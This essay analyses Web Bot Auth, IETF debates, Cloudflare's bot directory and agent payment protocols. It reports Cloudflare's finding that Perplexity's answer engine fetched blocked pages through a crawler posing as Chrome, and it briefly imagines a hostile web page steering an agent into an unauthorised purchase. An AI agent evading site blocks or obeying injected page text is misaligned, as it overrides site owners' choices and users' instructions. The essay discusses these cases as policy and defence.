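The railway fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, which ties the key to her domain, so the domain needs an ordinary website certificate. Web Bot Auth has no issuers of its own, but it still depends on certificate authorities and on whichever list of them the railway's server trusts.

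The signature in this example covers the railway's name but not the page or the contents of the request, so anyone who obtained it could reuse it anywhere on the railway's site until 10:01. That hardly matters for a fare search, but for a purchase the agent should also sign the page address and a hash of the order, which the protocol allows but does not require. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Singh (2026), in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, prefers 60 seconds, having found no verifier that rejected a repeated signature. The September draft's test examples last a century so that they stay valid, and they come with a warning not to copy them.

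To change keys, she publishes the new one beside the old one and later deletes the old one. Her address stays the same, so she keeps any reputation she has built. If someone steals her key, she can only delete it, because the protocol has no way to revoke a key. She can't notify the railway, which will keep accepting the thief's signatures until its stored copy of the directory expires. In the draft's sample directory, that takes a day.

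A certificate authority can at least announce that a certificate is void, even if browsers are slow to stop accepting it. On the other hand, no higher authority can void the woman's key the way browser makers voided DigiNotar's certificates. A site operator who objects to her agent can only block it from that site.

### What a valid signature does not prove

Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is benign, or whether it has permission to make the request. The protocol also does not identify the customer or record what she has authorised.

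Adding signatures doesn't fill these gaps. In one of the draft's examples, a person's agent works through a browser on someone else's server, and the agent and the browser both sign the request. The two signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

The railway gets a stable name under which it can record its own observations. If her-agent.example has behaved well for six months, the railway has some reason to expect it to behave well tomorrow. But an operator with a bad record, such as a ticket tout, can drop one address and start again under another, as often as every day. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Sites that want protection from touts will have to be wary of every new address, including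 those of honest newcomers.

Most web requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major state that a site that receives an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender", who may be a person, a bot or a bot trying to hide. Their draft doesn't require sites to treat unsigned requests differently, and in their view it gives sites no grounds to do so. They are right about the evidence, but the draft can't stop the railway from turning away every unsigned request that looks automated.

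### The laptop, the hosted agent and the research crawler

Under the draft's basic proposal, a bot's provider owns the key and signs the bot's requests. It is hard to say who the provider is for an open-source agent such as Goose, because Block publishes the code but the people who run copies on their own machines decide what those copies do.

Block could put one private key in Goose's code, so that every copy signed as Goose. Anyone could then copy the key from the public code and sign requests from any program with it. A site that blocked the key after one scraper abused it would also block every honest user of Goose. Meunier and Major advise against sharing a key between unrelated agents. Block could instead keep the key on its own servers and sign requests on demand, but it would then have to handle its users' traffic and take responsibility for it, which defeats much of the purpose of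 running an agent locally.

The alternative is for every user to make her own key, which creates a privacy problem. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person can be used to track her, and suggest keys that represent a role, a company or a named bot. That works for a news crawler, but an agent with a single user still makes her trackable, whatever the key is said to represent. Every site that sees her-agent.example can recognize a returning visitor, and sites can compare their records. She could keep changing the address, but then sites would not recognize her agent and she would lose the benefit of signing.

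Her directory also has to be online when a site looks for it, so she can't host it on a laptop that is often asleep. Singh points out that many individuals and small groups run agents from home networks or short-lived cloud machines and may not control a stable web address.

This obstacle looks easier to overcome than the other two. The directory is a small file, and the September draft lets an operator publish keys at a path on someone else's site instead of on her own domain. But websites don't have to support that option, and existing software may lag behind the draft. In July 2026 Singh reported that at least one major verifier still accepted only an older form of the Signature-Agent header.

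Singh proposes shared directories, in which a host publishes the keys of many small operators while each keeps its own private key. The host would give each operator a separate subdomain, because at least one widely used verifier treats all the keys in a directory as belonging to one agent, so a single abuser would damage the reputation of every operator listed there. Singh runs such a service and so has an interest in the idea. It would help the woman with the laptop, but it would also reintroduce a third party that could delete her key, or go offline and leave all its customers without a working directory. Singh suggests that hosts keep a public, append-only log of changes, similar to certificate transparency.

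Google has none of these difficulties. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that some agents on Google's servers sign their requests as agent.bot.goog. Google holds the private key, hosts the directory and has a well-known name. Many people use its agents, so the signature doesn't identify any one of them. Even so, Google signs only some of the requests and tells sites to keep checking IP addresses. A site that needs to respond quickly can answer first, check the signature afterwards and penalise the caller's later requests if the signature is false. This is reasonable for pages of text but would be reckless for ticket sales.

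A university's research crawler falls somewhere in between. The university has a domain, a server and staff, so it can easily publish a key, and signing could help the crawler a lot. Nottingham (2026) explains in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that a bot on rented infrastructure loses its reputation when its IP address changes and can suffer for the behaviour of others on the same address. A signature would let the bot keep the same identity when its address changed.

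It would not help a crawler that needs to go unrecognised. Suppose the researchers want to know whether the railway quotes higher fares to some visitors than to others. If their crawler identifies itself, the railway can show it a different page, and the study measures how the railway treats researchers. Nottingham mentions anecdotal evidence that some sites already hide prices from bots. Meunier and Major answer that an agent that doesn't want to identify itself should not use their protocol. The researchers would then have to send unsigned requests and hope that sites continue to accept them.

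### From Madrid to a working-group draft

The IETF first considered Web Bot Auth at an exploratory meeting in Madrid on 21 July 2025. According to the IETF (2025) minutes, Mark Nottingham, then representing Cloudflare, opened by arguing that sites already try to identify bots and do it badly. He wanted a method that small sites could afford and that wouldn't create a new central choke point.

The BBC, Google, OpenAI, Cloudflare and the web-hosting company Vercel then explained what they wanted from it. Vercel was verifying more than 100 bots using several methods and had seen programs impersonate Google's crawler. Google's crawler team wanted to stop other bots from damaging its reputation, and OpenAI wanted sites to be able to recognise its agents and let them in. All of these are established organisations, and none of the listed speakers represented people who run agents at home.

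Agents run on home computers came up anyway. Major asked how Vercel would handle a browser driven by an AI. Casey Gowrie of Vercel wasn't sure yet, but thought that agents in data centres should probably be verified. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, said the proposed charter deliberately left out agents running on laptops. The charter the IETF later approved doesn't exclude them and covers AI agents acting for end users, so the woman's agent now appears to be within the group's scope.

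The meeting voted 120 to 1, with 6 expressing no opinion, that the IETF was the right place for the work. The chairs had acknowledged that the proposal was still fuzzy, so the vote was to take up the subject, not to approve a design. Dennis Jackson asked for the charter to set out the risks.

An earlier version of the charter, *DRAFT Charter*, called for "particular attention" to any barriers the work might create for new bots and sites, and said the architecture should introduce no new "choke points" around bot identity. The approved text, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, acknowledges that new methods can burden bots and sites, and commits the group to "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks".

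The approved wording is weaker than the earlier text, which was concerned with control over who may take part. A "burden" can be just the work of adding some code, and an architecture can have no bottleneck on paper while nearly everyone relies on the same company's list. The group still promises to address the effects on the openness of the web in a later document on operations. It is not allowed to track or assign reputation, which keeps the IETF from ranking agents but leaves others free to do so.

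The IETF formed the group on 23 October 2025. Its first meeting, in Montréal on 4 November, went so badly for the proposal that the chairs skipped the detailed presentations. Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell wanted the group to agree on the problem before discussing a solution. The minutes (IETF, 2025) also record Campbell's view that client certificates would require fewer resources. Using them would have brought back the question of whose certificates a site should trust.

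Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can copy another operator's public key and host it at their own address. The September draft addresses a related attack, in which an attacker publishes their own key at their own address, then uses it to sign a request that names another operator's address. A careless server might find the key in its store, confirm the signature and attribute the request to the other operator. The draft therefore requires servers to look up the address and the key together, and to reject a key they learned from anywhere other than the address named in the request.

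Other objections had no technical fix. Daniel Gillmor described a case in which Consumer Reports, the American product-testing magazine, wants to see the prices shown to anonymous shoppers, but its bot has to identify itself. Samuel Schlesinger found the case compelling and said that helping a site block such a bot would be a bad outcome. Alissa Cooper doubted that identity was a good guide to behaviour. She expected commercial companies to be fine and wanted the group to concentrate on well-meaning independents with few resources. Nottingham, who had proposed the work, conceded that a few bots might come to dominate as they built up reputations.

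Gillmor also thought that bot operators and blockers would keep trying to outwit each other whatever the group did. In that case, he said, the protocol would achieve little except "a fast lane for well-resourced providers".

Meunier admitted the proposal had jumped to a solution, though he said it also aimed to give bots fair access. Schinazi said the chairs had perhaps "jumped the gun" and should have held another exploratory meeting. According to a later slide in the IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter*, the group had no clear view of its scope, and a requirements document would come before any architecture.

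The open process worked as intended, at least that day. People with no product to defend stopped two of the largest companies on the web from getting their design through at the first attempt. They may not be able to stop it altogether, because they have to keep turning up and the companies can pay people to do so.

Nottingham then tried to sort out the group's disagreements in a use-cases draft of April 2026. He found little controversy over reducing excessive traffic, auditing bots or separating bots from people in a site's statistics, none of which strictly requires knowing who runs a bot. The group disagreed about sites admitting only certain bots or showing them different content, because this usually does require knowing who runs them. Some people feared that every bot might eventually have to authenticate, which would make new bots harder to introduce. Others thought sites deserved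 more control after the growth in AI traffic. Nottingham noted that some bots are powerful too, so weakening bots does not always favour the stronger party.

The group discussed his draft online on 13 April. The agenda, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth WG Virtual Interim* (2026), also gave Sarah McKenna 20 minutes on the needs of responsible data collectors and Rescorla 20 minutes on an anonymous alternative. A reader commenting under Techdirt's *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF* says the minutes record a 7 to 2 vote in favour on the issue of excessive traffic from AI bots. If the comment is accurate, few people voted, and most of them backed the least disputed aim.

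The charter set a deadline of April 2026 for sending finished specifications to the IETF's steering group and August for the operational guidance. Both deadlines passed before the working group adopted the signature protocol. In July, the group gave 40 minutes each to the signature protocol and its anonymous rival, according to an IETF agenda (2026). Meunier and Major revised their text in August, and the working group adopted it on 1 September.

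Adoption makes the draft the group's starting point and gives the group control over changes, but it doesn't make the draft a standard. Before adoption, Meunier and Major had improved the text during 2026 by explaining what an address proves, what an unsigned request reveals and how long a stolen key keeps working. Those additions address the confusion about what the protocol is for, but they can't resolve Gillmor's worry about what sites would do with it.

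### The EFF's objection

In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had helped to create Let's Encrypt, made a similar argument to the public. EFF accepts that AI bots can slow sites down or knock them offline, and calls protection from overly aggressive bots a positive goal. But it objects to cryptographic identity because it would let sites block "anyone they wish", including competitors, dissidents and people who haven't paid. A site could admit only approved bots and charge for approval. Large companies would pay, while researchers, archivists and start-ups would lose access. EFF is also concerned about journalists' investigations and tools that make websites usable for people with disabilities.

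The most common reply is that sites can't sustain the present situation. Chris Needham of the BBC told the Madrid meeting that bots made 23% of requests to bbc.com and took between 10 million and 100 million pages a day, even though the BBC used robots.txt to ask many of them to stay away. He added that smaller, custom-built sites were being overwhelmed.

Wider estimates are harder to interpret. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a proposal for limiting bots without tying requests to a particular sender, says that bots account for a large fraction of the traffic to many sites. At the Madrid meeting, Nottingham put non-human traffic from outside browsers at 30% but also said that bots had overtaken people in 2024, so the two claims clearly don't refer to the same measure.

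A share of requests is also a poor measure of harm. Sending a stored copy of an old news story takes a server almost no work, while for a fare search it may have to query several databases. That may explain some of the argument among Techdirt's readers. One, who runs several very old websites, reported spending thousands of hours on defences against AI companies' crawlers. Techdirt's writer replied that Techdirt did nothing to keep AI scrapers out and had seen no flood of them, and another reader suggested that a site with little text would hardly notice. These accounts are anecdotal, but the BBC's figure and the complaints from small sites show that the burden is real for some sites.

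It is unclear whether Web Bot Auth would reduce bot traffic. A bot that ignores robots.txt and routes its requests through other people's computers has no reason to sign them, and the charter excludes techniques for telling such bots apart from ordinary visitors. Signatures would let a site limit honest bots more precisely and avoid blocking them by mistake when an abuser shares their IP address. To cut traffic from dishonest bots, the site would still have to detect them by other means or restrict unsigned requests in general, and EFF fears the latter.

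The argument from impersonation is stronger. If a scraper calls itself Google's crawler, a site may let it in because of the name, or blame Google for the damage. A signature prevents this without an approved list, because a site only has to check that the visitor holds Google's key. EFF's article doesn't discuss impersonation. A small archive with a good reputation would benefit in the same way, although scrapers are probably less likely to impersonate it.

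A third reply concerns the rights of people who run websites. In *Some Thoughts on the Open Web*, Nottingham (2026) argued in January that nobody can be forced to publish openly. Serving pages costs money, and many publishers feel that AI companies take their work and send back few readers. He expects publishers to find tools for control elsewhere or put their pages behind paywalls if standards bodies refuse to provide those tools. He also notes that blocking disliked bots is already very common.

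He offers no measurements, but the prediction is plausible, and an open page that excludes some bots is better for most readers than a page behind a login. The argument is weaker when the public has an interest in checking the site itself. For example, a landlord's listing service shouldn't be able to choose which researchers test it for discrimination, and a signature would make that choice easier.

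EFF and its critics are partly arguing about different traffic. A signature helps a bot that sites would otherwise block along with its whole cloud provider. It makes no difference to a bot that now gets in unnoticed, unless sites start turning away unsigned automation. Meunier and Major let each site decide whether to do that, but they also allow a site to hand the checking to the network company in front of it. A small site that does so will often end up with that company's default.

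## Cloudflare's directory of verified bots and signed agents

Cloudflare acts as a reverse proxy for websites, which means its servers receive each request first and pass on only the ones they allow. According to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026), 23.9% of all websites used Cloudflare on 16 July 2026, up from 20.9% in the December count by W3Techs (2025).

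Critics sometimes quote a much larger number. Luke Hogg and Tim Hwang wrote in Tech Policy Press that more than 82% of the web uses Cloudflare to detect bots, which conflicts with the 20% of websites they gave in the same paragraph. The larger figure is probably Cloudflare's share of the sites where W3Techs can identify a reverse proxy, which leaves out about three-quarters of all sites. Even the 20% figure is a share of sites rather than visits, and some of those sites may not use Cloudflare's bot controls.

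Under Web Bot Auth, anyone who runs an agent can publish a key without asking permission. But if the agent visits a site that uses Cloudflare to filter its traffic, such as a railway's, Cloudflare's servers check the signature. How the agent's request is then treated depends partly on whether the agent is on a list that Cloudflare keeps.

### Getting on the list

Cloudflare calls the crawlers and agents it has approved "Verified". To apply, an operator needs a Cloudflare account and must fill in a form for BotBase, the company's database of known bots. Laxman, writing for Cloudflare in *BotBase for Operators*, explains that operators must state what their agent does, how it uses the pages it reads, and whether they run it themselves or carry other people's traffic. They also choose whether Cloudflare will recognise it by a Web Bot Auth signature or by its network addresses.

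Until August 2026, Cloudflare's staff judged every application by hand against an internal rubric. New applications per year have grown about sevenfold since 2023, so software now does the first review. It checks for duplicates, tests whether the name the agent sends is distinctive, and confirms that the signature or address list works. An agent that passes can enter the directory immediately, and staff review the doubtful cases.

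These checks mainly concern identity. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* also requires a Verified agent to obey robots.txt, have no record of evading site owners' preferences or attacking sites, and keep to a reasonable request rate, which the policy doesn't quantify.

If Cloudflare rejects her application, she can now read the reason in the dashboard. Under an earlier version of Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, the dashboard gave no reason and she would have had to ask customer support. She can also correct the application and resubmit it, which should be enough if the problem was a broken key file. If Cloudflare thinks her agent is abusive and she disagrees, she can only resubmit to Cloudflare, since the policy doesn't name anyone else who could hear her case.

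Approval also gives an agent less access than it used to. Cloudflare's bot controls once admitted every Verified bot by default. Cloudflare ended that on 1 July 2026 (*Your site, your rules*, 2026), so a Verified agent now gets in only where the site's settings allow its category. The controls still block unverified bots by default. Since 15 September, the default settings for newly added sites have also kept agents off pages that carry advertising, because Cloudflare assumes the owner wants people to see those pages. If a fare-comparison site funded by advertising joined in October and kept the default settings, it would turn away the woman's agent even if Cloudflare had verified it.

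Cloudflare can also remove a service from its "global allowlist". Its examples of breaches include traffic that doesn't match the declared purpose, network addresses shared with others, and unfixed security holes. The last could be a problem for an open-source project, since people keep running old copies long after a fix comes out.

In October 2026 Cloudflare outlined a less drastic measure than removal, "trust bands" that rate how consistently a Verified bot obeys robots.txt and slows down when a site tells it to (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*). Cloudflare plans to publish the bands and later let customers use them to decide which bots to admit, though it has given no date. The bands would be a real improvement on a one-time check, and publishing them would give operators some warning before Cloudflare removed their bots. But Cloudflare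 can only rate behaviour it observes, and an agent with one user produces little of it.

### A thousand requests a day

Cloudflare used to exclude bots with low traffic because it looked for bots in a sample of its traffic and might miss those that made few requests. Its earlier *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains.

Suppose each user of an agent generates 60 requests a day. The number of users, *n*, has to satisfy

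60 × *n* > 1,000, so *n* > 16.7

The agent needs at least 17 users, who together make 1,020 requests a day. In practice the number would be higher, because Cloudflare sees only the requests that go to its customers' sites. If a quarter of the requests go to those sites, each user contributes 15 a day and the agent needs 67 users. A company with a hosted agent could probably reach that in its first week.

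The calculation assumes that all the users share one identity. If 10,000 people each ran Goose with their own key, Cloudflare would see 10,000 separate agents, each making 60 requests a day, and none would qualify. To qualify alone, the woman would have to send a request about every 86 seconds, day and night, which would put more load on the sites she visits. Nemethi reported in August 2025 that Cloudflare also delisted bots whose traffic went quiet and relisted them when it returned.

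The current policy has no minimum, and Cloudflare doesn't seem to have announced the change. The old rule may still apply in some cases, because staff still review doubtful applications and their rubric was never public. The July 2026 version of Cloudflare's *Verified bots* divides Verified bots into "Direct" ones, where only one operator can send requests under the name, and "Intermediary" ones, where many people use a service run by someone else. On paper, the woman's agent now qualifies as "Direct" if she runs it only for herself with her own key. It's unclear whether Cloudflare would welcome tens of thousands of such applicants, since Laxman describes a directory of "hundreds of bots".

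### How Goose became a signed agent

The Intermediary label replaced signed agents, a category Cloudflare introduced in August 2025 for agents that end users direct, as opposed to crawlers that serve a single company. The agent's infrastructure or remote browser had to sign requests with Web Bot Auth, and the agent had to follow Cloudflare's policy.

The first signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Browserbase and Anchor Browser supply browsers that run on remote servers, and ChatGPT agent uses one on OpenAI's servers. In all three cases, a company controls the machine that holds the private key. Cloudflare added its own remote browser, Browser Rendering, as a signed agent on the same day.

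Goose differs from the other three agents because Block designed it to run on users' own machines. Cloudflare nevertheless described all four as having remote browsers that their customers use. Most likely, Goose qualified when it worked through a remote browser, whose operator held the key and signed the requests. Alternatively, Block could have signed them on its own server. Neither company explained the arrangement in the announcement.

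Under either arrangement, the signature would come from a company's server, not the laptop. If the woman's copy of Goose drove the ordinary browser on her laptop, it would have no signature that Cloudflare recognised unless she made a key and applied separately. Goose's inclusion is therefore good evidence that an open-source project can get recognition for traffic that passes through a hosted service, but weak evidence that Cloudflare recognises open-source agents running at home.

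Hosted services raise a problem that Cloudflare calls transitive trust. A railway may trust Browserbase without trusting everyone who uses its browsers. Cloudflare is experimenting with an extra header in which the service names the customer behind each request. Its staff concede that this kind of trust may not extend "beyond the users who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy.

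### The removal of Perplexity

Earlier that August, Cloudflare had removed Perplexity from its list after some customers complained that Perplexity was reading their pages even though they had disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's investigation in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*.

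Corral and colleagues bought several new domains, which no search engine had indexed, and added robots.txt files that disallowed all bots. They also blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. Perplexity still gave detailed answers when they asked about the sites' content. They report that after a block, the requests came from something posing as Chrome on a Mac, using network addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Across Cloudflare's network, they attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to this disguised crawler and 20 to 25 million to the declared one.

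Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, which read robots.txt and stopped crawling. When Cloudflare removed the robots.txt instruction and showed a block page instead, ChatGPT stopped again. Cloudflare took Perplexity off the Verified list and added its disguised crawler to a blocking rule available to all customers, including those with free accounts.

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) offers two main defences. The first is that an assistant that fetches a page to answer a person's question differs from a crawler that copies millions of pages in advance. Perplexity says it neither stores the pages its assistant fetches nor trains on them, and warns of a "two-tiered internet" in which access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of a person's tools. The second is that Cloudflare mistook Browserbase's traffic for Perplexity's. Perplexity says it sent fewer than 45,000 requests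 a day through Browserbase, which would be at most 1.5% of the disguised traffic Cloudflare reported. It also says Cloudflare obscured its methods and declined to answer questions.

The second defence casts some doubt on Cloudflare's traffic figures, because Corral and colleagues identified the disguised crawler with machine learning and network signals but didn't publish enough for an outsider to repeat the analysis. The defence does much less to explain the test domains. If Cloudflare's account is accurate, something fetched those pages so that Perplexity could answer questions about them, despite a block on Perplexity's crawlers. Using Browserbase to fetch them would still have meant getting round the block.

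Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer said Cloudflare's screenshots showed "that no content was accessed", according to Dataconomy, and later said the bot was not Perplexity's. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the detailed answers that Corral and colleagues describe. The argument about acting for a person is stronger, and many people would accept it as a reason to ignore robots.txt, but it doesn't justify posing as Chrome after a site has blocked access.

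Signatures might have settled part of the dispute. If Browserbase had signed all its requests, Cloudflare could have separated them from Perplexity's own traffic, though it would still have needed to know which customer sent each one.

The evidence against Perplexity was fairly good, but the procedure was poor. Cloudflare received the complaints, designed the test, judged the results and chose the penalty. Corral and colleagues mention no appeal. Perplexity published its reply after the removal, whereas Symantec had months to answer the browser makers. Perplexity could try to persuade Cloudflare to reconsider or go to court, though its best-known case over agents is against Amazon.

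Rijo reports that Cloudflare was still citing the removal as a precedent in October 2026. Since July, Cloudflare has also added a broader penalty to its policy, under which it may revoke Verified status for every bot an organisation runs if one follows the policy while another breaks it.

### One company in several roles

Critics of the directory object that Cloudflare decides which agents are trustworthy, punishes those that misbehave, and sells websites the tools to block the rest. The directory also lists Cloudflare's own products, including Browser Rendering and a service that scans web addresses for threats. Hogg and Hwang ask whether Cloudflare would put a new crawler on its block list if it competed with one of the company's partners. They give no example of this happening, but an outsider would find it hard to detect.

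Nemethi argues that Cloudflare has a commercial incentive to use manual vetting and traffic minimums, because they make the Verified badge reliable and Cloudflare can sell a reliable badge to large customers. He considers these rational business decisions and accepts that the system works well for the sites that pay for it. But he objects that new and specialised agents start at a disadvantage if the most widely accepted sign that an agent is trustworthy depends on one network's list.

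Some critics have an obvious financial interest. Perplexity's product depends on reading other people's pages, and companies that sell scraping services lose business when bot controls work. Their warnings about the open web therefore deserve some scepticism, as does Cloudflare's defence of its own system. Nemethi writes from the perspective of agent developers, and the site that published his article now promotes its own "Department of Machine Verification", so it has a stake in who does the verifying. Hogg and Hwang work for the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy organisation, and don't appear to have a scraping business to protect. They reach much the same conclusion about concentrated power, so it can't be dismissed as scrapers' self-interest.

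Cloudflare's main reply is that site owners make the final decision. They can block a Verified agent or write a rule that admits an unverified one, so they have more freedom than browser makers gave them over certificates. But many small sites will probably keep their default settings. Cloudflare describes the loss of trusted status across more than 20% of web domains as "a deterrent with teeth". It could hardly have that effect if most owners judged each agent for themselves.

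The directory is also public, so anyone can look up the bots Cloudflare recognises, how it classifies them, and their traffic patterns. This helps operators whose agents are in the wrong category, and researchers studying which bots are listed. But only the applicant sees a rejection and the reason for it, so nobody outside Cloudflare can tell how often independent agents apply and fail, or whether the company treats similar applicants alike.

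### Letting others keep lists

A third reply is that Cloudflare's list doesn't have to be the only one. In October 2025 it proposed a format for registries, which are essentially lists of web addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone could write such a list, and any site could import it. For example, a group of universities could list research crawlers, and a disability charity could list accessibility tools.

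The proposal came out of a problem with Amazon's AgentCore service, which runs agents for many customers. Amazon wanted each customer to sign separately so that websites wouldn't have to treat them all as one agent. Cloudflare therefore needed a way to take in large numbers of keys. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*, Cloudflare also published demonstration code that lets a web server load several registries at once. An agent can add a "card" that gives details such as its operator's name.

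Guerreiro and Meunier of Cloudflare and Kirazci of Amazon are developing the format at the IETF in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*. They published their latest revision on 27 October 2026, but the working group has not adopted it.

The format still requires trust in whoever keeps a list. *Registry* (Guerreiro, Meunier and Kirazci, 2025), a set of slides for the Montréal meeting, states, "Lists are curated. Clients trust the maintainer." The benefit would be that with several maintainers, an agent refused by one could apply to another. A site that checks signatures on its own server could use the charity's list without involving Cloudflare. A railway that leaves the checking to Cloudflare would need Cloudflare to accept that list too, which the file format can't require it to do.

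Cloudflare's *Say it once* describes a feature that adds the names of bots from BotBase, the company's own list, to customers' robots.txt files, based on the categories each customer wants to keep out. A bot's classification therefore affects the instructions a site publishes as well as the requests Cloudflare blocks.

Akamai, a competing network company, also keeps its own catalogue of known bots and lets customers define categories for others. W3Techs found Akamai in front of only 0.8% of websites in December 2025, but many of its customers are large. Among sites with a known reverse proxy, Cloudflare's share falls from 84% overall to about 61% in the top 1,000. An operator that Cloudflare has accepted may therefore also need Akamai's recognition to reach the site of a big shop or airline.

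Google hosts its own agents' keys, leaves each site to check the signatures, and relies on its well-known name rather than a list. But since September, Cloudflare has treated a crawler that gathers pages for both search and AI training as belonging to both categories, so a customer who blocks training can end up blocking Google's search crawler. PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026) notes that such crawlers can avoid this by meeting four disclosure requirements. It also reports that Google's John Mueller dismissed Cloudflare's format for stating how AI systems may use a page, saying it has no effect on any crawler. Google can take that position because few sites would risk disappearing from its search results, whereas a site loses no visitors by turning away an agent searching fares for one woman.

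## Visa, Mastercard and the FIDO Alliance: which agents may pay

A signed request identifies the agent calling the railway's site, which is probably enough for a fare search. Before taking a card payment for a ticket, the railway also wants to know whether the card network has enrolled the agent, whether the cardholder authorised this particular purchase, and who loses the money if she disputes it.

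Visa and Mastercard connect the bank that issued a customer's card to the bank that collects payments for a shop, and they write rules both banks follow. If the customer contests a payment, her bank can reverse it through a chargeback, which recovers the money from the shop's bank.

Most of these rules assume that a person is at the keyboard. For many online payments, the customer's bank examines up to 150 pieces of data about the device and how the buyer is using it. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a guide by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that agents tend to fail this check because an agent in a data centre has no typing rhythm and never touches a screen. The bank then texts the customer a one-time code, which the agent can't read. A shop can charge a stored card without the customer present, as for a subscription, but only if the customer approved an earlier payment to that shop,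 so this doesn't help an agent that has just found the shop.

### One ticket under Visa's protocol

Visa published its *Trusted Agent Protocol* in October 2025, after working on it with Cloudflare. According to the protocol, a shop has to establish that it is dealing with a recognised agent, that the agent acts for a specific user, and that the user's instructions cover the purchase.

Suppose the woman puts her laptop aside and uses a travel company's agent, which Visa has enrolled. She adds her card, and Visa replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number of little use to a thief. She asks for one ticket, under £60, before Friday, and approves the instruction with a passkey, a private key that her phone unlocks with her fingerprint.

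The agent starts by looking at fares. Its requests carry the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, with a tag that marks them as browsing and a nonce, a random value that the agent uses only once. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Cloudflare can check the signature on the railway's behalf. Besides the usual Web Bot Auth checks, its server looks up the agent's public key in Visa's directory, checks that no recent request used the same nonce and reads the tag. The article's sample signature is valid for an hour, which would be risky for a payment if the nonce didn't prevent reuse.

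An agent with a valid signature still fails if its key isn't in the directory, which Visa hosts. Under Web Bot Auth, the agent's operator could publish the key on their own domain.

The agent finds a seat for £48 and asks Visa for a payment credential. Visa checks the agent's signature against its registry before releasing one. FBT Gibbons describes the protocol as rejecting spending outside the customer's limits, so an attempt to buy a £75 first-class seat should fail before it reaches her bank.

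At the checkout, the agent sends a request with a payment tag and two further items. One identifies the customer, so that the railway can match her to an existing account. The other is a signed payment container, which includes a hash of the payment details. The railway can repeat the calculation:

Hash(payment details received) = hash the agent signed → match

If the values differ, someone has changed the details since the agent signed them. If they match, the railway sends the payment to its own bank, which passes it through Visa to the woman's bank, and her bank can still refuse it.

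In July 2026, Visa announced that agents had made live purchases in Europe, involving more than 30 banks but only four merchants, according to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*. Visa reports that passkeys secured every purchase.

### When the agent buys the wrong ticket

Suppose the £48 ticket turns out to be non-refundable and for five in the morning. Nobody stole anything, the price was under her limit, and all the signatures are valid.

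Under US law, who bears the loss when an agent makes a payment its user didn't intend depends partly on the kind of card. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that if a customer gives an agent access to her bank account, the law presumes that she authorised its transfers, even ones that went beyond what she intended, so she would probably bear the loss on a debit card. On a credit card, she can dispute goods or services that she didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. If she wins, the merchant usually loses the money. Goodwin adds that large merchants can shift this risk to the agent's company by contract, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

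*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's rules for agent payments to 18 April 2026. The rules lean towards making the customer responsible. TinyFish quotes a clause that treats the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The rules also require defined payment instructions and storage of order confirmations for 120 days. Those records show what the agent bought but not how it interpreted the customer's words. TinyFish also found that neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public dispute guide has a code for a purchase that an agent got wrong.

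Liability is more settled for fraud than for an agent's misunderstanding. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Reshmi Suresh of the payment processor Worldpay writes that if the agent authenticated properly, the customer's bank generally carries the risk of fraud, as it does for other token payments. But Suresh finds no agreed answer for a customer who complains that her agent misunderstood her. American Express has promised to back its card members' purchases by registered agents, though this doesn't settle what the shop loses.

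### What Mastercard and Google do differently

Mastercard launched Agent Pay in April 2025, along with what it calls Agentic Tokens (Mastercard, 2025). Agent Pay recognises agents much as Visa's protocol does, using signed requests, the same two tags and a directory, which Mastercard hosts. An agent in Visa's directory is not automatically in Mastercard's.

Mastercard's more distinctive contribution is Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google to record what a customer authorised. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* tells participating shops to check a chain of three linked credentials. In outline, the bank vouches for the customer's key, the customer signs the limits she sets for the agent, and the agent signs a record of what it did within them. The format lets the holder reveal some fields and withhold others, so a shop need not see everything the bank sees.

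Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) works similarly, using two signed statements called mandates. An Intent Mandate records what the customer wants, and a Cart Mandate records the actual basket. If a hostile web page led the agent to order six first-class tickets, the basket would not match the intent she had signed, and a shop or bank that compared the two could stop the sale.

These records should help with disputes over limits a computer can check, such as price, date or number of seats. They help much less with what the customer never mentioned. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight with an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The booking meets every stated condition, but most people would never have agreed to it. A cryptographic signature proves that the customer gave an instruction, however vague it was.

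Verifiable Intent and AP2 also do not specify which agents may take part. A customer can sign a valid mandate for an agent that no network has enrolled. FBT Gibbons' *The Gatekeepers of Agentic Commerce* points out that a purchase can be legally sound and still fail because the payment layer requires approved credentials.

### Who can enrol an agent

Visa approves agents for its programme in stages. An operator starts in a test environment, which takes about ten working days to connect to, then moves to certification and finally goes live. Visa must approve each move. The operator must also register the agent's key with the Visa Agent Registry Service and meet security and compliance requirements.

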